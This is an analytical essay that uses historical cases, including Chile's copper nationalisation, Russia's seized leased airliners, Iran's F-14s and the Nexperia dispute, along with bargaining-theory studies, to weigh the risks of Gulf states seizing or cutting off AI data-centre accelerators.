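Salvador Allende won the presidency in 1970 after promising to nationalise the mines, and Congress unanimously approved the constitutional change in July 1971. *Expropriation Without Compensation* (Edwards, 2025) reconstructs how Allende's government calculated compensation. The government started with each mine's book value, made some deductions, and then subtracted all profits since 1955 above 12% of book value a year. By this calculation, Chile owed the two companies nothing for their three big mines, and the companies owed Chile nearly $390 million.

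| | Kennecott | Anaconda |
|---|---|---|
| Gross investment in Chile, 1945–65 | $53 million | $347 million |
| Share of company earnings from Chile, mid-1960s | 13% | 67% |
| Official result for its main mines, 1971 | owed Chile $310 million | owed Chile $78 million |
| Later claim | $276 million | $325 million |
| Settlement, 1974 | $68 million | $253 million |

Unlike Anaconda, Kennecott recovered something. Moran (1973), in *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations*, estimated that it left with at least $93 million, which was the $80 million loan plus interest. Its entire Chilean business had a book value of only $69 million before the deal, so by that measure it was more than fully compensated. But the deal had also revalued the mine at $286 million, and Kennecott claimed about $178 million for the shares it still held, for which Chile had paid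 nothing.

The companies settled only after a military coup overthrew Allende in September 1973. The new government wanted good relations with the United States and agreed terms with both companies in 1974. Kennecott got a quarter of its claim and Anaconda more than three-quarters. The claims covered different assets and the junta had its own reasons to settle, so this difference does not prove that alliances do harm. It does show how narrow Kennecott's protection was, since the guarantees covered the loan but not the shares or Kennecott's control of the mine.

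Chile's leverage came partly from local skill. According to Moran, the country produced about 712,000 tonnes of copper in 1971, 13% more than in the companies' best year, although costs had risen and output was well below the 1,054,000 tonnes projected in the expansion plan. Chile's leverage also grew with the US copper price, which rose by about half between 1964 and 1969. The left argued that Chile would have captured the whole windfall if it had already owned the mines.

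Washington's opposition did not prevent the takeover. The US government spent $8 million supporting Allende's opponents and voted against international loans to Chile, but it never disputed Chile's right to nationalise, only the compensation. According to Resources' *Expropriating the Foreigner*, most countries by then also accepted that a state could take foreign property and argued about the price.

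Kennecott had also built most of its alliances outside Chile. Decker and Bucheli argue that a government needs a coalition of groups that expect to gain before it can expropriate, and Allende's coalition was unusually broad. Even a leading conservative senator said his party did not oppose nationalising the large mines if the terms were fair. Bucheli found in *Multinational Corporations, Business Groups, and Economic Nationalism* that a Chilean partner with ties to powerful business groups protected foreign oil companies in Chile from hostile government action. American tenants in the Gulf will find it hard to copy this, because their main local partners belong to the host governments.

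### Market power and OPEC

Moran himself offered an explanation in which sunk investment matters much less. In *Nuevo trato a las materias primas*, he argued that leverage in a raw-materials industry belongs to whoever controls the stage that newcomers find hardest to enter.

The difficult stage in the banana business was shipping and distribution. When nationalists in Central America pressured the United Fruit Company, it sold many of its plantations in Guatemala and Panama to local farmers or the government. It bought 23% of its bananas from independent growers in 1963 and apparently none in 1966, so these growers absorbed most of the swings in the market. In aluminium, the difficult stage was refining, which took enormous amounts of capital and electricity, and Jamaica and Guinea gained little leverage from their rich deposits of ore. Bolivia nationalised its tin mines in 1952 but still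 had to send the ore to smelters in England and Texas that the former owners controlled.

In Moran's view, host countries gained leverage over foreign oil and copper companies because production, the hardest stage of those industries to enter, took place on their territory. Sunk investment alone does not explain this leverage. A plantation is as hard to move as an oil well, yet Guatemala gained less leverage over United Fruit than Saudi Arabia gained over Aramco's owners.

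The timing of the gains in oil also favours this explanation. Saudi royalties rose only from 78.7 cents a barrel in 1963 to 83.4 cents in 1966, according to *The Role of Expropriation* (1981). Total payments to governments across the Persian Gulf, a different measure, jumped from 86 cents a barrel in 1970 to $1.24 in 1971, according to *Resources*. The companies' investments were already sunk in the 1960s, but by 1971 buyers could no longer easily find the oil elsewhere.

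Cooperation among the hosts increased the leverage this scarcity gave them. A company that faces one demanding government can threaten to pump more oil in the country next door, but the threat is empty if the neighbours are making the same demands. Yet OPEC, founded in 1960, achieved fairly little in its first decade. Its members could credibly threaten to cut supplies only after a fuel shortage in Europe, the closure of the Suez Canal and a lack of tankers, and they won much higher payments at Tehran in 1971. Coordination seems to have had little effect until there was a shortage to exploit. MEED describes the result as one cartel replacing another, with states taking over from companies.

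Copper exporters also cooperated, but with less success. Chile, Peru, Zambia and the Congo dropped the companies' fixed prices during the Vietnam War, when open-market prices were higher. They failed to get the companies' price when the open market was below it. Moran warned that customers would come to treat such countries as suppliers of last resort and look for copper elsewhere. Chile's experience suggests that a host without a strong cartel can seize a mine, but may then struggle to earn as much from it as hoped.

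Vernon's theory still explains the rise in Chile's share of the copper companies' profits, which OPEC cannot. That share grew from 16% in 1930 to 69% by the mid-1960s, in figures that Moran took from Vernon. The rise began long before the oil exporters organised, and it looks much like the gradual shift the theory predicts. The most reasonable reading is that sunk investment kept the companies from leaving as their terms got worse, and that scarcity determined how much and how quickly the terms worsened. Vivoda (2011), in *Bargaining Model for the International Oil Industry*, similarly treats the deal between an oil company and a host as one bargain nested among many others, at home and abroad.

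Moran's test is not encouraging for the Gulf's AI plans, because the hardest stage to enter, designing and making the accelerators, happens elsewhere. Aluminium may be the closest comparison, except that the Gulf has the cheap energy and capital that Jamaica and Guinea lacked. If power for data centres became scarce enough in the United States, the Gulf's position would improve, much as Saudi Arabia's did when American oil production fell behind demand. But the UAE and Saudi Arabia do not bargain jointly over chips, so each would risk losing tenants to the other.

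### Limits of the famous cases

These cases are famous because governments took something valuable. Few people would write a book about a mining company that kept its original terms for thirty years. Edwards cites a count of only 16 mining expropriations worldwide in the 1960s. Governments also became more welcoming to investors later. Wint and Grosse (2005), in *Has the obsolescing bargain obsolesced?*, cite United Nations figures showing that 95% of changes to countries' investment policies between 1991 and 2002 went in that direction.

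The cases are also less independent than they seem. Four Gulf states got their first shares of the oil companies through a single agreement, so their success is closer to one observation than to four. Governments also learned from each other. According to a CIA cable that Edwards quotes, Fidel Castro spent two hours on the phone with Allende after the 1970 election, urging him not to repeat Cuba's mistakes in dealing with the United States.

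Looking at one country isn't enough to separate the causes either. By 1973 Saudi Arabia had sunk investment on its soil, a largely Saudi workforce, scarce oil and allies in OPEC, and a historian can build a convincing explanation around any of them. Comparing Kennecott with Anaconda doesn't isolate the effect of their alliances. Both faced the same government in the same year, but Anaconda had invested more than six times as much in Chile since the war and depended on it for most of its earnings. Studies of many companies and countries can separate the causes better, because some hosts had one of these advantages without the others.

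The oil and copper cases are least informative about resupply. Producers needed foreign equipment, and the journalist Norman Gall thought the way Chile nationalised its mines virtually guaranteed trouble getting supplies and technology. But Chile produced more copper in 1971 than in any year under the companies. The deposits were still there, and the machinery did not need replacing every few years.

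## Seized equipment that needed foreign parts

A jet aircraft is more like an AI data centre than a copper mine is, because both need a steady supply of parts that only a few companies make. Russia has kept hundreds of leased airliners since 2022, and Iran flew American fighters for more than four decades after the United States stopped supplying parts for them. In 2025, the Dutch government took partial control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, and China responded by blocking exports from the company's Chinese factories.

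### Russia's leased airliners

Russian airlines had 515 leased aircraft when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, according to Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026). The European Union banned supplying Russia with aircraft, parts, maintenance and insurance, and the leasing companies demanded their planes back. In March Russia banned exports of aircraft and aircraft equipment. Its Government Resolution No. 412 then let airlines keep the leased planes and insure them under Russian rules. Russia also moved hundreds of foreign-owned jets to its own aircraft register, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurers Must Pay Up for Jets Seized by Russia, UK Judge Rules* (2025).

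The EU had announced its ban on aircraft parts before Russia decided to keep the planes. Returning the planes would not have restored the supply of parts, so the ban could no longer deter a seizure. The United States had the same problem in Sri Lanka in 1963, after it suspended aid.

Russian airlines kept the fleet going partly by stripping some jets to repair others, Reuters reported in August 2022. A year later, Reuters found in customs records that at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts had reached them since May 2022, with the help of intermediaries in several countries, including the UAE.

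More than three years after the cut-off, most of the planes were still in use. McGuireWoods, a law firm that represented one of the leasing companies, wrote in July 2025 that the aircraft in a large London insurance case had, with very few exceptions, never left Russia and were still operating there. 4 Pump Court (2025), a set of London barristers, said only that most were still in Russia and carrying passengers. In November 2026 Russia's transport ministry proposed extending Resolution 412 to the end of 2028, so it apparently expects the planes to be useful for at least two more years. They may still be less safe and more expensive to run than before, because an airline that buys parts through intermediaries pays more, waits longer, and cannot ask Boeing or Airbus for help with a fault.

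The London case covered 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, insured for more than $4.5 billion. The leasing companies had one policy for war risks and another for everything else, so the two groups of insurers argued over why the planes had been lost. If the airlines had made a commercial decision to keep them, the "all risks" insurers would have had to pay. Butcher (2025), in *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims*, ruled that the companies lost the planes on 10 March 2022 because of the Russian export ban, and that the war-risk insurers were liable. AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, said it would receive about $1 billion, according to Aviation Week's *AerCap Wins Mega Claim Against War Risk Insurers*. It had claimed $3.4 billion, but settlements had reduced that to around $2 billion.

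In May 2026 the High Court rejected claims by two insurers trying to recover about $340 million after paying AerCap (Corry 2026, *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London*). In a further trial over the Russian airlines' own insurance, reinsurers argue that Russian law prevents the leasing companies from claiming against them directly (Law360, *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers*).

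Insurers would probably have the same argument if a Gulf company kept a tenant's accelerators. G42 is a business, but its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, so it might be hard to tell whether the company or the state had made the decision.

Russia ended up paying for many of the planes. Some were returned, bought out or seized abroad. Of the 407 that remained, Russian airlines had settled the leasing companies' claims on 204 by 2025. AerCap alone received $572 million for aircraft at Ural and S7. The airlines had a reason to settle because a plane whose ownership is disputed may be seized when it lands in another country. A data centre never has to leave the host's territory, so its owners would lack this leverage.

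### Iran's F-14s

Iran ordered 80 F-14 Tomcats in the 1970s, when the F-14 was one of the world's most advanced fighters and the Shah was a close American ally. The order included ten years of spare parts and replacement engines. According to The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats*, the United States had delivered 79 of the jets by the 1979 revolution and refused to sell parts for them afterwards.

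Iran kept its F-14s flying far longer than the CIA expected. The CIA's *Iran* (1980), written in May of that year, described mechanics already stripping some F-14s for parts and predicted that few, if any, would be airworthy after December. Iraq invaded in September, and Iran had about a dozen F-14s flying patrols within days, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Persian Cats*. Iranian F-14s were still flying 45 years later.

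The number that could fly at any one time is uncertain. Two CIA estimates from 1984, in *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* (March) and *Iran's Air Force* (September), are far below Smithsonian magazine's figure for that year.

| Date | Working F-14s | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 1980 | 30 of 76 | CIA |
| End of 1983 | 14–20 | CIA |
| July 1984 | 10–15 of 70 | CIA |
| 1984 | 40 | Smithsonian magazine |
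| 1986 | 25 | Smithsonian magazine |
| 1990s and 2000s | about 24 | The Space Review |
| Early 2026 | 10 | The Space Review |

The CIA may have counted too few working aircraft in March 1984, because its analysts relied on satellite photographs and assumed that aircraft in shelters did not work unless the photographs showed activity nearby. Smithsonian magazine relied heavily on Iranian pilots, who were proud of the aircraft and may have remembered too many. The estimate of two dozen for the 1990s suggests that either the CIA's figures were too low or the fleet recovered after the war ended in 1988.

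On any of these counts, the fleet shrank unevenly, unlike the chips in the simple bargaining model, which decline at a steady rate. Fewer than half the F-14s were working within two years of the revolution, but a small group lasted for decades. Stripping grounded aircraft produces this pattern because their parts keep the others working until the supply runs out. By September 1984, the CIA thought the Iranians had nearly exhausted that supply.

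The new government also purged more than a third of its fully qualified fighter pilots, and ground crews sabotaged some of the aircraft. Many technicians had left with the Americans, and Smithsonian magazine attributes the decline to a shortage of skilled mechanics rather than parts. About 120 foreign technicians did or supervised the most difficult maintenance in 1984.

Iran's access to a part depended on who else used it. Tyres and seats were easy to get. Electronics were available at inflated prices and by roundabout routes, but the CIA described F-14 parts as "almost impossible to obtain" because only the United States had them. Iran bought parts for its military Boeing 707s and 747s by re-registering the planes as civilian. At the end of 1983, all 12 of its air force's 747s were still in working order. These planes had seen much less combat than the fighters, so access to parts explains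 only some of the difference in their condition.

Iran did later find some F-14 parts, often with American help. During the Iran-Contra affair of the mid-1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, hoping to free American hostages. Jalopnik's *Iran Was The Last Country Flying The F-14 Tomcat, Here's Why* reports that the sales included F-14 parts. Arms dealers also bought surplus parts from the US government and resold them. The GAO, the US government's audit office, found that because of poor controls, the Pentagon had sold sensitive equipment, including F-14 parts, to the public through a liquidation website. Iran needed these sources because even in 2007 it could make only about 15% of the parts itself, according to a US customs investigator quoted by CBS News. The Pentagon stopped selling F-14 parts that January. A month later it mistakenly sold 1,385 parts that fitted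 the F-14 and other aircraft, but it recovered all but two of them, according to DVIDS, a US military news service.

A shortage of one small component could disable an expensive system. Iran had received 284 of the F-14's long-range Phoenix missiles by late 1978, but stopped using them in 1986 because it had run out of their thermal batteries. Deliberate damage was less effective. Technicians from Hughes, the missiles' maker, sabotaged 16 of them before leaving Iran, but a former Iranian officer told Smithsonian magazine that Iran later repaired all 16 with parts stolen from the US Navy.

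Iran never gave the F-14s back, and the embargo did not change its policy towards the United States. Israeli airstrikes destroyed most of the remaining aircraft in 2025 and 2026.

### Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. It is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and owned by Wingtech, a Chinese company. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, intervened under the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since it came into force in 1952. This allowed him to block or reverse company decisions, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The order also froze Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and staff for a year, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains.

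The government said that Nexperia's chief executive had improperly transferred money, technology and other assets to a foreign entity. At the request of other board members, an Amsterdam court separately suspended him and placed all but one of the company's shares under a trustee.

China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. The company made its wafers, the discs that chips are cut from, in Hamburg and Manchester. But about 70% of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan that packaged and tested the chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The Dutch government had gained a say over the headquarters and the designs, but most of the finished chips were in China.

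Within weeks, Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico. TechRepublic's *Netherlands Pauses Move to Seize Chinese-Owned Chipmaker Nexperia* (2025) describes a six-week standoff that threatened to halt car production in several countries.

A trade deal between the United States and China, in which China promised to let chip shipments resume, offered a way out of the dispute. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls the suspension a "constructive step" in response to Chinese goodwill. Both sides gave something up, but China gave up only a measure it had adopted in retaliation for the order that started the dispute.

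Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia, because the court's measures remained in force. In late October, during the standoff, Nexperia's Dutch headquarters had stopped supplying wafers to the Chinese plants, and almost a year later the plants still could not get any from the European factories, according to Yicai Global. Nexperia said it had not stopped shipping wafers altogether and was selling some directly to customers. Wingtech lost 406 million yuan (about $60 million) in the first half of 2026, after a profit of 474 million yuan a year earlier, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026).

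The Chinese business found new suppliers quickly. It began looking for other wafers in late 2025 and bought larger ones from Chinese manufacturers, with each wafer yielding more than twice as many chips. Its top executive said it reached mass production in less than 11 months (Zhang, 2026, *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*). Yicai Global, also relying on the company's management, gave a less positive account, with early production runs in July and August and a Dongguan plant still recovering in September.

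The European side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct this work, with fines of up to €300 million if it does, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia say that Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries, which have in effect separated from the rest of the group. Fourteen months after the intervention, each side is paying to rebuild the part of the company it lost.

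### Speed, smuggling and who gave way

The Nexperia cut-off hurt carmakers quickly because they need new chips for every car. An airline already has its planes and needs only enough parts to keep them flying. A data centre that lost resupply would at first be more like the airline. The equipment already installed would keep running, but any expansion would stop immediately.

Smuggling is most useful when a small part can get a large machine working again. One pump or circuit board may return an airliner to service, and smuggled power supplies or network cards could help a data centre in the same way. But a host that wanted to replace 100,000 accelerators would need to smuggle close to 100,000 of them, which would be harder to hide than the trade in aircraft parts.

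Local substitutes helped Nexperia's Chinese business because several Chinese companies could make the wafers it needed for simple transistors. Iran had little success making engine parts for its older F-4 fighters, even with Swiss and Filipino help. Advanced accelerators are much more like the engine parts than the transistors in how hard they are to make locally.

Russia and Iran did not give in, but they were already fighting wars and had lost most of their trade with the supplying countries. The Netherlands had far more to lose, because its intervention endangered car factories across Europe and it wanted to stay on reasonable terms with China. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are more like the Netherlands. They are rich trading states that want to keep working with their supplier, so they would probably settle sooner than Russia or Iran would. The United States would also have reason to settle,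 however, because a cut-off would hurt American tenants and cost Nvidia sales.

These cases don't indicate how likely a Gulf government is to seize anything, because Russia and Iran kept their aircraft after a war and a revolution, respectively, had already ruined relations with the countries that supplied them.

### How accelerators differ from aircraft

An accelerator has few moving parts. The fans and pumps that cool it wear out, but many companies make them. The accelerator may therefore run for years without its maker's support, although the host would not get software fixes and might struggle to run new AI models.

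A failed part also does less harm in a data centre than in a plane. A missing part can ground a plane, and flying without it can kill people. If 5% of a data centre's accelerators fail, operators can usually move the work to the other 95%. They can also take parts from the dead machines, which should work better than it did for the F-14s because a large data centre has thousands of nearly identical servers. If chips lost value only through physical wear, the experience of Russia and Iran would suggest that a cut-off is a weak deterrent.

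But accelerators also lose value as better ones come out, and aircraft lose much less value this way. A ten-year-old Airbus takes about as long to fly from Moscow to Vladivostok as a new one, and a Russian airline's domestic competitors face the same sanctions. During Iran's war with Iraq, one or two Iranian F-14s were often enough to make Iraqi pilots turn back. The F-14s were old by the 1990s, but they were still the most capable aircraft Iran had.

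A seized data centre would have to compete with data centres that were still getting new chips. Suppose, for illustration, that each year's accelerators do 40% more computation with the same electricity. After four years, a competitor with the newest chips could do nearly four times as much work as the host while paying for the same amount of power, even if none of the host's chips had failed.

The harm from a cut-off would depend on what the host wants the chips for. A government that needed computing for its own ministries or armed forces could keep using old accelerators for years, as Russia does with its airliners, and might accept a cut-off. One that wanted to rent computing to the world's leading AI companies would soon have trouble finding customers. The Abu Dhabi campus depends on such customers, so a cut-off would threaten its main purpose long before the chips stopped working.

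## What studies across many companies and countries found

Most foreign investors never face a seizure or a cut-off, and studies of many companies can show how their ordinary bargains turn out. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Stephen Kobrin of the Wharton School examined 563 US manufacturing subsidiaries in 49 developing countries. He concluded that relative bargaining power explained the terms these companies got, but that their bargains did not generally obsolesce.

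A host could still gain where the technology was mature and the factory had few links to the company's plants elsewhere. Where technology kept changing and companies spread production across several countries, he expected the bargain to obsolesce very slowly and thought the company's power might grow. He noted that oil companies had won back some power when they moved into deep water and other difficult areas that needed more advanced technology.

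### Ownership as a measure of success

Kobrin measured success by the share of each subsidiary that the American parent owned. Many governments wanted local investors to hold part of every foreign business, so a parent that kept 100% had presumably got the terms it wanted. He began with 203 large US companies that made at least a fifth of their sales abroad, dropped oil, mining and a few other industries, and surveyed those with factories in developing countries.

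He then estimated how the parent's share varied with several factors at once, including the industry's spending on research and development (R&D), the share of the parent's exports that went to its own affiliates, the size of the host's economy and the host's limits on foreign ownership. Because no parent can own more than 100%, he used a statistical model designed for data with an upper limit.

R&D mattered more than links between plants, although the two tended to go together. A host country could hardly learn to design new products from a factory that did almost no research. According to official figures that Kobrin cites, US companies spent $260 million in 1982 on R&D by or for their subsidiaries in developing countries, compared with $37.6 billion on R&D by and for the parent companies at home.

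Kobrin acknowledged that ownership is a crude measure. Suppose a parent ends up with 60% of a subsidiary. If the parent wanted 100% and the host wanted it to have 50%, the parent won a fifth of the disputed share. If the parent wanted 66% and the host 40%, it won about three-quarters. Kobrin had too few subsidiaries for some companies, and too few companies in some countries, to estimate what each side had wanted.

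He also observed each subsidiary only once, so he had to infer how bargains change by comparing industries. If companies with new technology own more of their subsidiaries than companies with old technology, a company that keeps renewing its technology should be able to keep its share. But most foreign food companies in Mexico had arrived before a 1973 law that limited foreigners to 49% of most businesses, so a large stake might reflect an early arrival rather than a strong bargaining position.

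The sample may also make investors look safer than they were. He removed eleven companies he had contacted because they no longer manufactured in developing countries. If some had left because their terms got worse, he excluded cases that would have supported Vernon.

### India and Mexico after entry

*Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory* (Vachani, 1995) followed foreign manufacturers in India over time and found that their bargains obsolesced after the government passed restrictive legislation. Vachani distinguished between winning one negotiation and holding a position over many years. A company that enters with 100% ownership and later falls to 40% did better at the start than one that enters with 51% and keeps it, but the second company held its position better.

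Some factors that helped companies get a large stake mattered less for keeping it, or had a different effect. *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains* (Eden and Molot, 2002) summarises a study by Vachani, which it dates to 1973–85. According to this summary, companies with more advanced technology and larger investments were better at stopping their bargains from obsolescing. American companies kept less of their original share than European ones. A company may get something in return for a smaller stake, so a reduction need not be a defeat. Vachani, unlike earlier researchers, took account of such benefits.

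Vachani's results agree with Kobrin's about technology, but they cast doubt on the idea that manufacturers are generally safe. A government can shift many bargains at once by changing the rules for every foreign company. A researcher who looks at each company only once could easily miss this. But the results cover only India, which had an unusually restrictive policy at the time.

Mexico's car industry seems to have gone the other way. *Agenda Setting and Bargaining Power* (Bennett and Sharpe, 1979) reconstructs the negotiations of 1960–64, partly from interviews with officials and executives. Mexican plants assembled imported kits, and a new government wanted companies to make at least 60% of each vehicle in the country. Its planners also proposed to admit only three to five manufacturers, require majority Mexican ownership and restrict model changes.

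The Mexican government had strong leverage because the world's carmakers copied each other's investments. Mexicans bought only 65,000 cars and trucks in 1962, but no carmaker wanted to leave the market to a rival. Eighteen companies applied, and they accepted the 60% rule with little resistance. Yet the government admitted ten of them and dropped the ownership and model rules for carmakers.

Bennett and Sharpe give much of the credit to the companies' home governments. The US ambassador told the industry minister that Washington would look unfavourably on excluding American firms. Japan, which bought about 70% of Mexico's cotton exports, threatened to buy less unless Mexico admitted Nissan. Mexico admitted the company two years after the deadline. Some Mexican officials knew that Japan could not easily find similar cotton elsewhere, but their ministries were feuding and the president did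 not back a tougher line.

Bennett and Sharpe argued that the carmakers' bargaining position improved once they had built their factories. Dealers, parts makers, workers and car owners would all suffer if a company left, so the company could call on them as allies. The government never again had the power to restructure the industry.

However, the article's detailed evidence stops in 1964, and this argument is about what came later. Mexico did win some further concessions. From 1969 it required carmakers to gradually offset their parts imports with exports, and in 1977 it raised the export requirement. A host may therefore be able to demand more from a foreign company even if it can't remove it.

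### When governments nationalised oil

Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, studied oil nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2006. They compared the same country in different years, which removes the effect of permanent features such as geography. Governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak. In an earlier version, described in a VoxEU column, they covered 73 nationalisations up to 2002. They measured prices there against their long-run trend, and institutions by the limits on the executive's power and the level of democracy.

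A tax that rose with the oil price would give the government most of the windfall and still leave the company a reason to invest. In their model, a high price can lead to a seizure instead because the government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer. As in Thomas and Worrall's model, the government keeps its word only because it expects future gains, and a price spike makes the immediate gain from seizure larger relative to those.

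These results fit the timing of the oil takeovers, but most of the events fall in a single decade. Wilson and Wright (2015), in *Autocratic Legislatures and Expropriation Risk*, list the nationalisations in autocracies from the same data. Each of the 61 entries is a year in which one country nationalised, and 52 of them are in the 1970s, with only three later.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE have four entries each, all between 1972 and 1976, but these were steps in two gradual takeovers rather than eight independent decisions. The UAE does not appear again after 1975, although foreign companies still held 40% of Abu Dhabi's main onshore concession and oil prices spiked at the end of the 1970s and rose again in the 2000s. This is some evidence that high oil prices alone do not lead Abu Dhabi to seize foreign assets.

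The finding about institutions is less useful for the Gulf. When Wilson and Wright separated types of autocracy, they found that constraints on the ruler were associated with fewer oil seizures in military and party regimes, but not in monarchies and personal dictatorships. In the second group, which includes Saudi Arabia and the UAE, having a legislature was associated with slightly more seizures.

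Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, covered 65 producers from 1945 to 2005 and counted the founding of a national oil company as nationalisation. He also found that high prices and weak constraints mattered, and added that governments were more likely to nationalise after others had done so. His explanation is that the first countries to act reduce the risk of retaliation for those that follow.

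Fear of the investor's home government may once have been decisive in preventing expropriation. Research on oil contracts described in FREE Policy Briefs found that expropriation was not feasible while the oil companies' home governments posed a credible military threat. After that threat faded, companies delayed their commitments, and tax payments came two years later in countries with weak institutions than in countries with strong ones. This resembles the slow start that Thomas and Worrall recommend.

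### Replacing the theory or keeping it

By the early 2000s, most scholars of international business thought the obsolescing bargain was no longer a useful model. Few governments still screened foreign investors, and many competed to attract them. Eden and colleagues proposed a "political bargaining model" that, like Vernon's, considers each side's goals, resources and constraints, but does not assume that the terms will worsen for the investor.

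| | Obsolescing bargain | Political bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the talks | Entry, then taxes, profits and other terms | Any policy that affects the industry, repeatedly |
| Parties | One company and one host | Often several companies and a government, with home governments and international bodies also involved |
| Goals | In conflict | Different, but typically compatible |
| Measure of success | Share of ownership the company keeps | Which side comes closest to its goals |
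| Expected direction | Towards the host | Depends on the case |

The newer model better accounts for rivalry between investors. In Canada, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler had become insiders long before Honda, Toyota and Hyundai built plants there in the 1980s. Eden and Molot say their arrival turned a two-sided bargain into a three-sided one, in which the older companies wanted to protect their privileges and the newcomers wanted to share them. A Gulf state that hosts several American companies could face similar negotiations.

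But Kobrin could test the original theory because it predicts that power will move towards the host. In the political bargaining model, the result depends on everyone's goals, resources and constraints, so almost any outcome fits unless the researcher measures these before the talks begin. This makes the model a good checklist for a negotiator but much less useful for forecasting.

Eden and colleagues kept Vernon's original theory as a rare special case. They noted that Vernon had predicted in 1998 that conflict between companies and governments would return, and they saw early signs of this in Russia and Venezuela. A few years later, according to VoxEU, ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips had to abandon multi-billion-dollar investments in Venezuela, and Shell sold control of a Russian oil field to state-controlled Gazprom after an environmental agency threatened its licence. These cases all come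 from oil, where Vernon's theory had always worked best.

### Applying the results to accelerators

Kobrin's findings suggest that the supplier is in a strong position, because accelerators improve every year or two and Nvidia designs them outside the Gulf, much as American manufacturers kept their research at home in 1982. Tenants appear less secure. OpenAI has fast-changing technology of its own, but a company that mainly runs servers relies on skills that G42's engineers can learn, so it is more like a manufacturer with mature technology.

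His measure of success, the foreign share of ownership, would be misleading in Abu Dhabi. G42 is building the campus, so the foreign share could be close to zero. That would count as a complete victory for the host, even though the host would still need US permission for every new generation of chips.

None of these samples seems to include a rich host country that paid for the plant. Foreign manufacturers usually brought capital as well as technology, and in India a large investment helped a company hold its position. The Gulf states have plenty of capital, so tenants can't count on that advantage. The chip supplier loses less of its leverage, because money doesn't help a host that isn't allowed to buy the chips.

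The samples also lack a supplier whose own government licenses each shipment. Washington and Tokyo influenced Mexico's car policy by linking it to other issues, such as cotton, and the Japanese threat would have hurt Japan's own textile mills. An export licence is more precise because refusing it directly affects the data centre in dispute. Bhaumik, Estrin and Narula (2024), in *Integrating host-country political heterogeneity into MNE–state bargaining*, describe a two-tier process in which governments first agree on rules and companies then bargain within them. The first tier, which can include an investment treaty, is usually meant to protect companies from the host. In the Gulf it also determines whether the equipment arrives.

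Licensing also weakens the kind of leverage that Mexico gained from competition among carmakers. Bennett and Sharpe thought Mexico would have had much less power if the carmakers had colluded instead of following one another into the market. US export rules can have an effect similar to collusion, because Nvidia and its American rivals can compete for a Gulf customer only within the limits that Washington sets.

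The oil studies are the hardest to apply to AI chips, but the reasoning about price spikes could carry over. A shortage would make the accelerators already in the Gulf more valuable. If the host expected the shortage to last, later deliveries would also become more valuable, and the host would have more to lose from a cut-off. The risk to tenants would be greatest in a severe shortage that everyone expected to end soon.

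## How fast AI chips age and what resupply requires

The bargaining model assumed that chips lose either 15% or 35% of their value each year, and its results depended heavily on which rate was used. Real accelerators don't lose value at a single rate. One may work for eight years, stay on its owner's books for six and fall well behind the newest model within two, so people who disagree about how long chips last are often using different definitions of lifespan.

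### Physical failure

The failure rate that most people quote for AI chips, about 9% a year, counts interruptions to a training job rather than chips that had to be replaced, as *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli 2026) explains. The figure comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, an accelerator launched in 2022. The job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the stoppages, and faults in GPU memory caused another 72. Over a year, that would be about nine faults for every hundred chips. Most memory errors go away once the chip stops using the bad part of its memory and restarts.

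Records of actual replacements give much lower rates. Delta, an academic supercomputer in Illinois, ran 448 A100s (the H100's predecessor) for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. Its operators replaced four A100s and two H100s, which is 0.36% a year for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. The H100 rate is very uncertain because it rests on only two replacements. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s, an older model, at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years. Only 0.4% of them had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip cannot correct.

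Cloud companies have generally retired chips that still worked. Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, when the model was nine years old by Zeoli's count. Microsoft's cloud dropped the V100 at eight years, and both companies dropped the K80 at about seven. A Gulf host that lost its supply of new chips in 2027 could probably keep most of its existing chips running into the 2030s, though the newest accelerators may prove less durable because they use more power and sit closer together.

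### Accounting life

In their accounts, companies spread a chip's cost over its useful life, which they estimate themselves. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to expenses if its expected life is four years and $5,000 if it is eight. A longer estimate therefore raises current profits without any change to the chip itself.

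The four largest cloud and AI infrastructure companies now use lives of five to six years for their servers.

| Company | Expected life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 6 years | Raised from 4 in 2023 |
| Amazon | 5 years for some equipment | Cut from 6 in 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | Raised from 5 in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Up to 6 years | Raised from 4 in 2022 |

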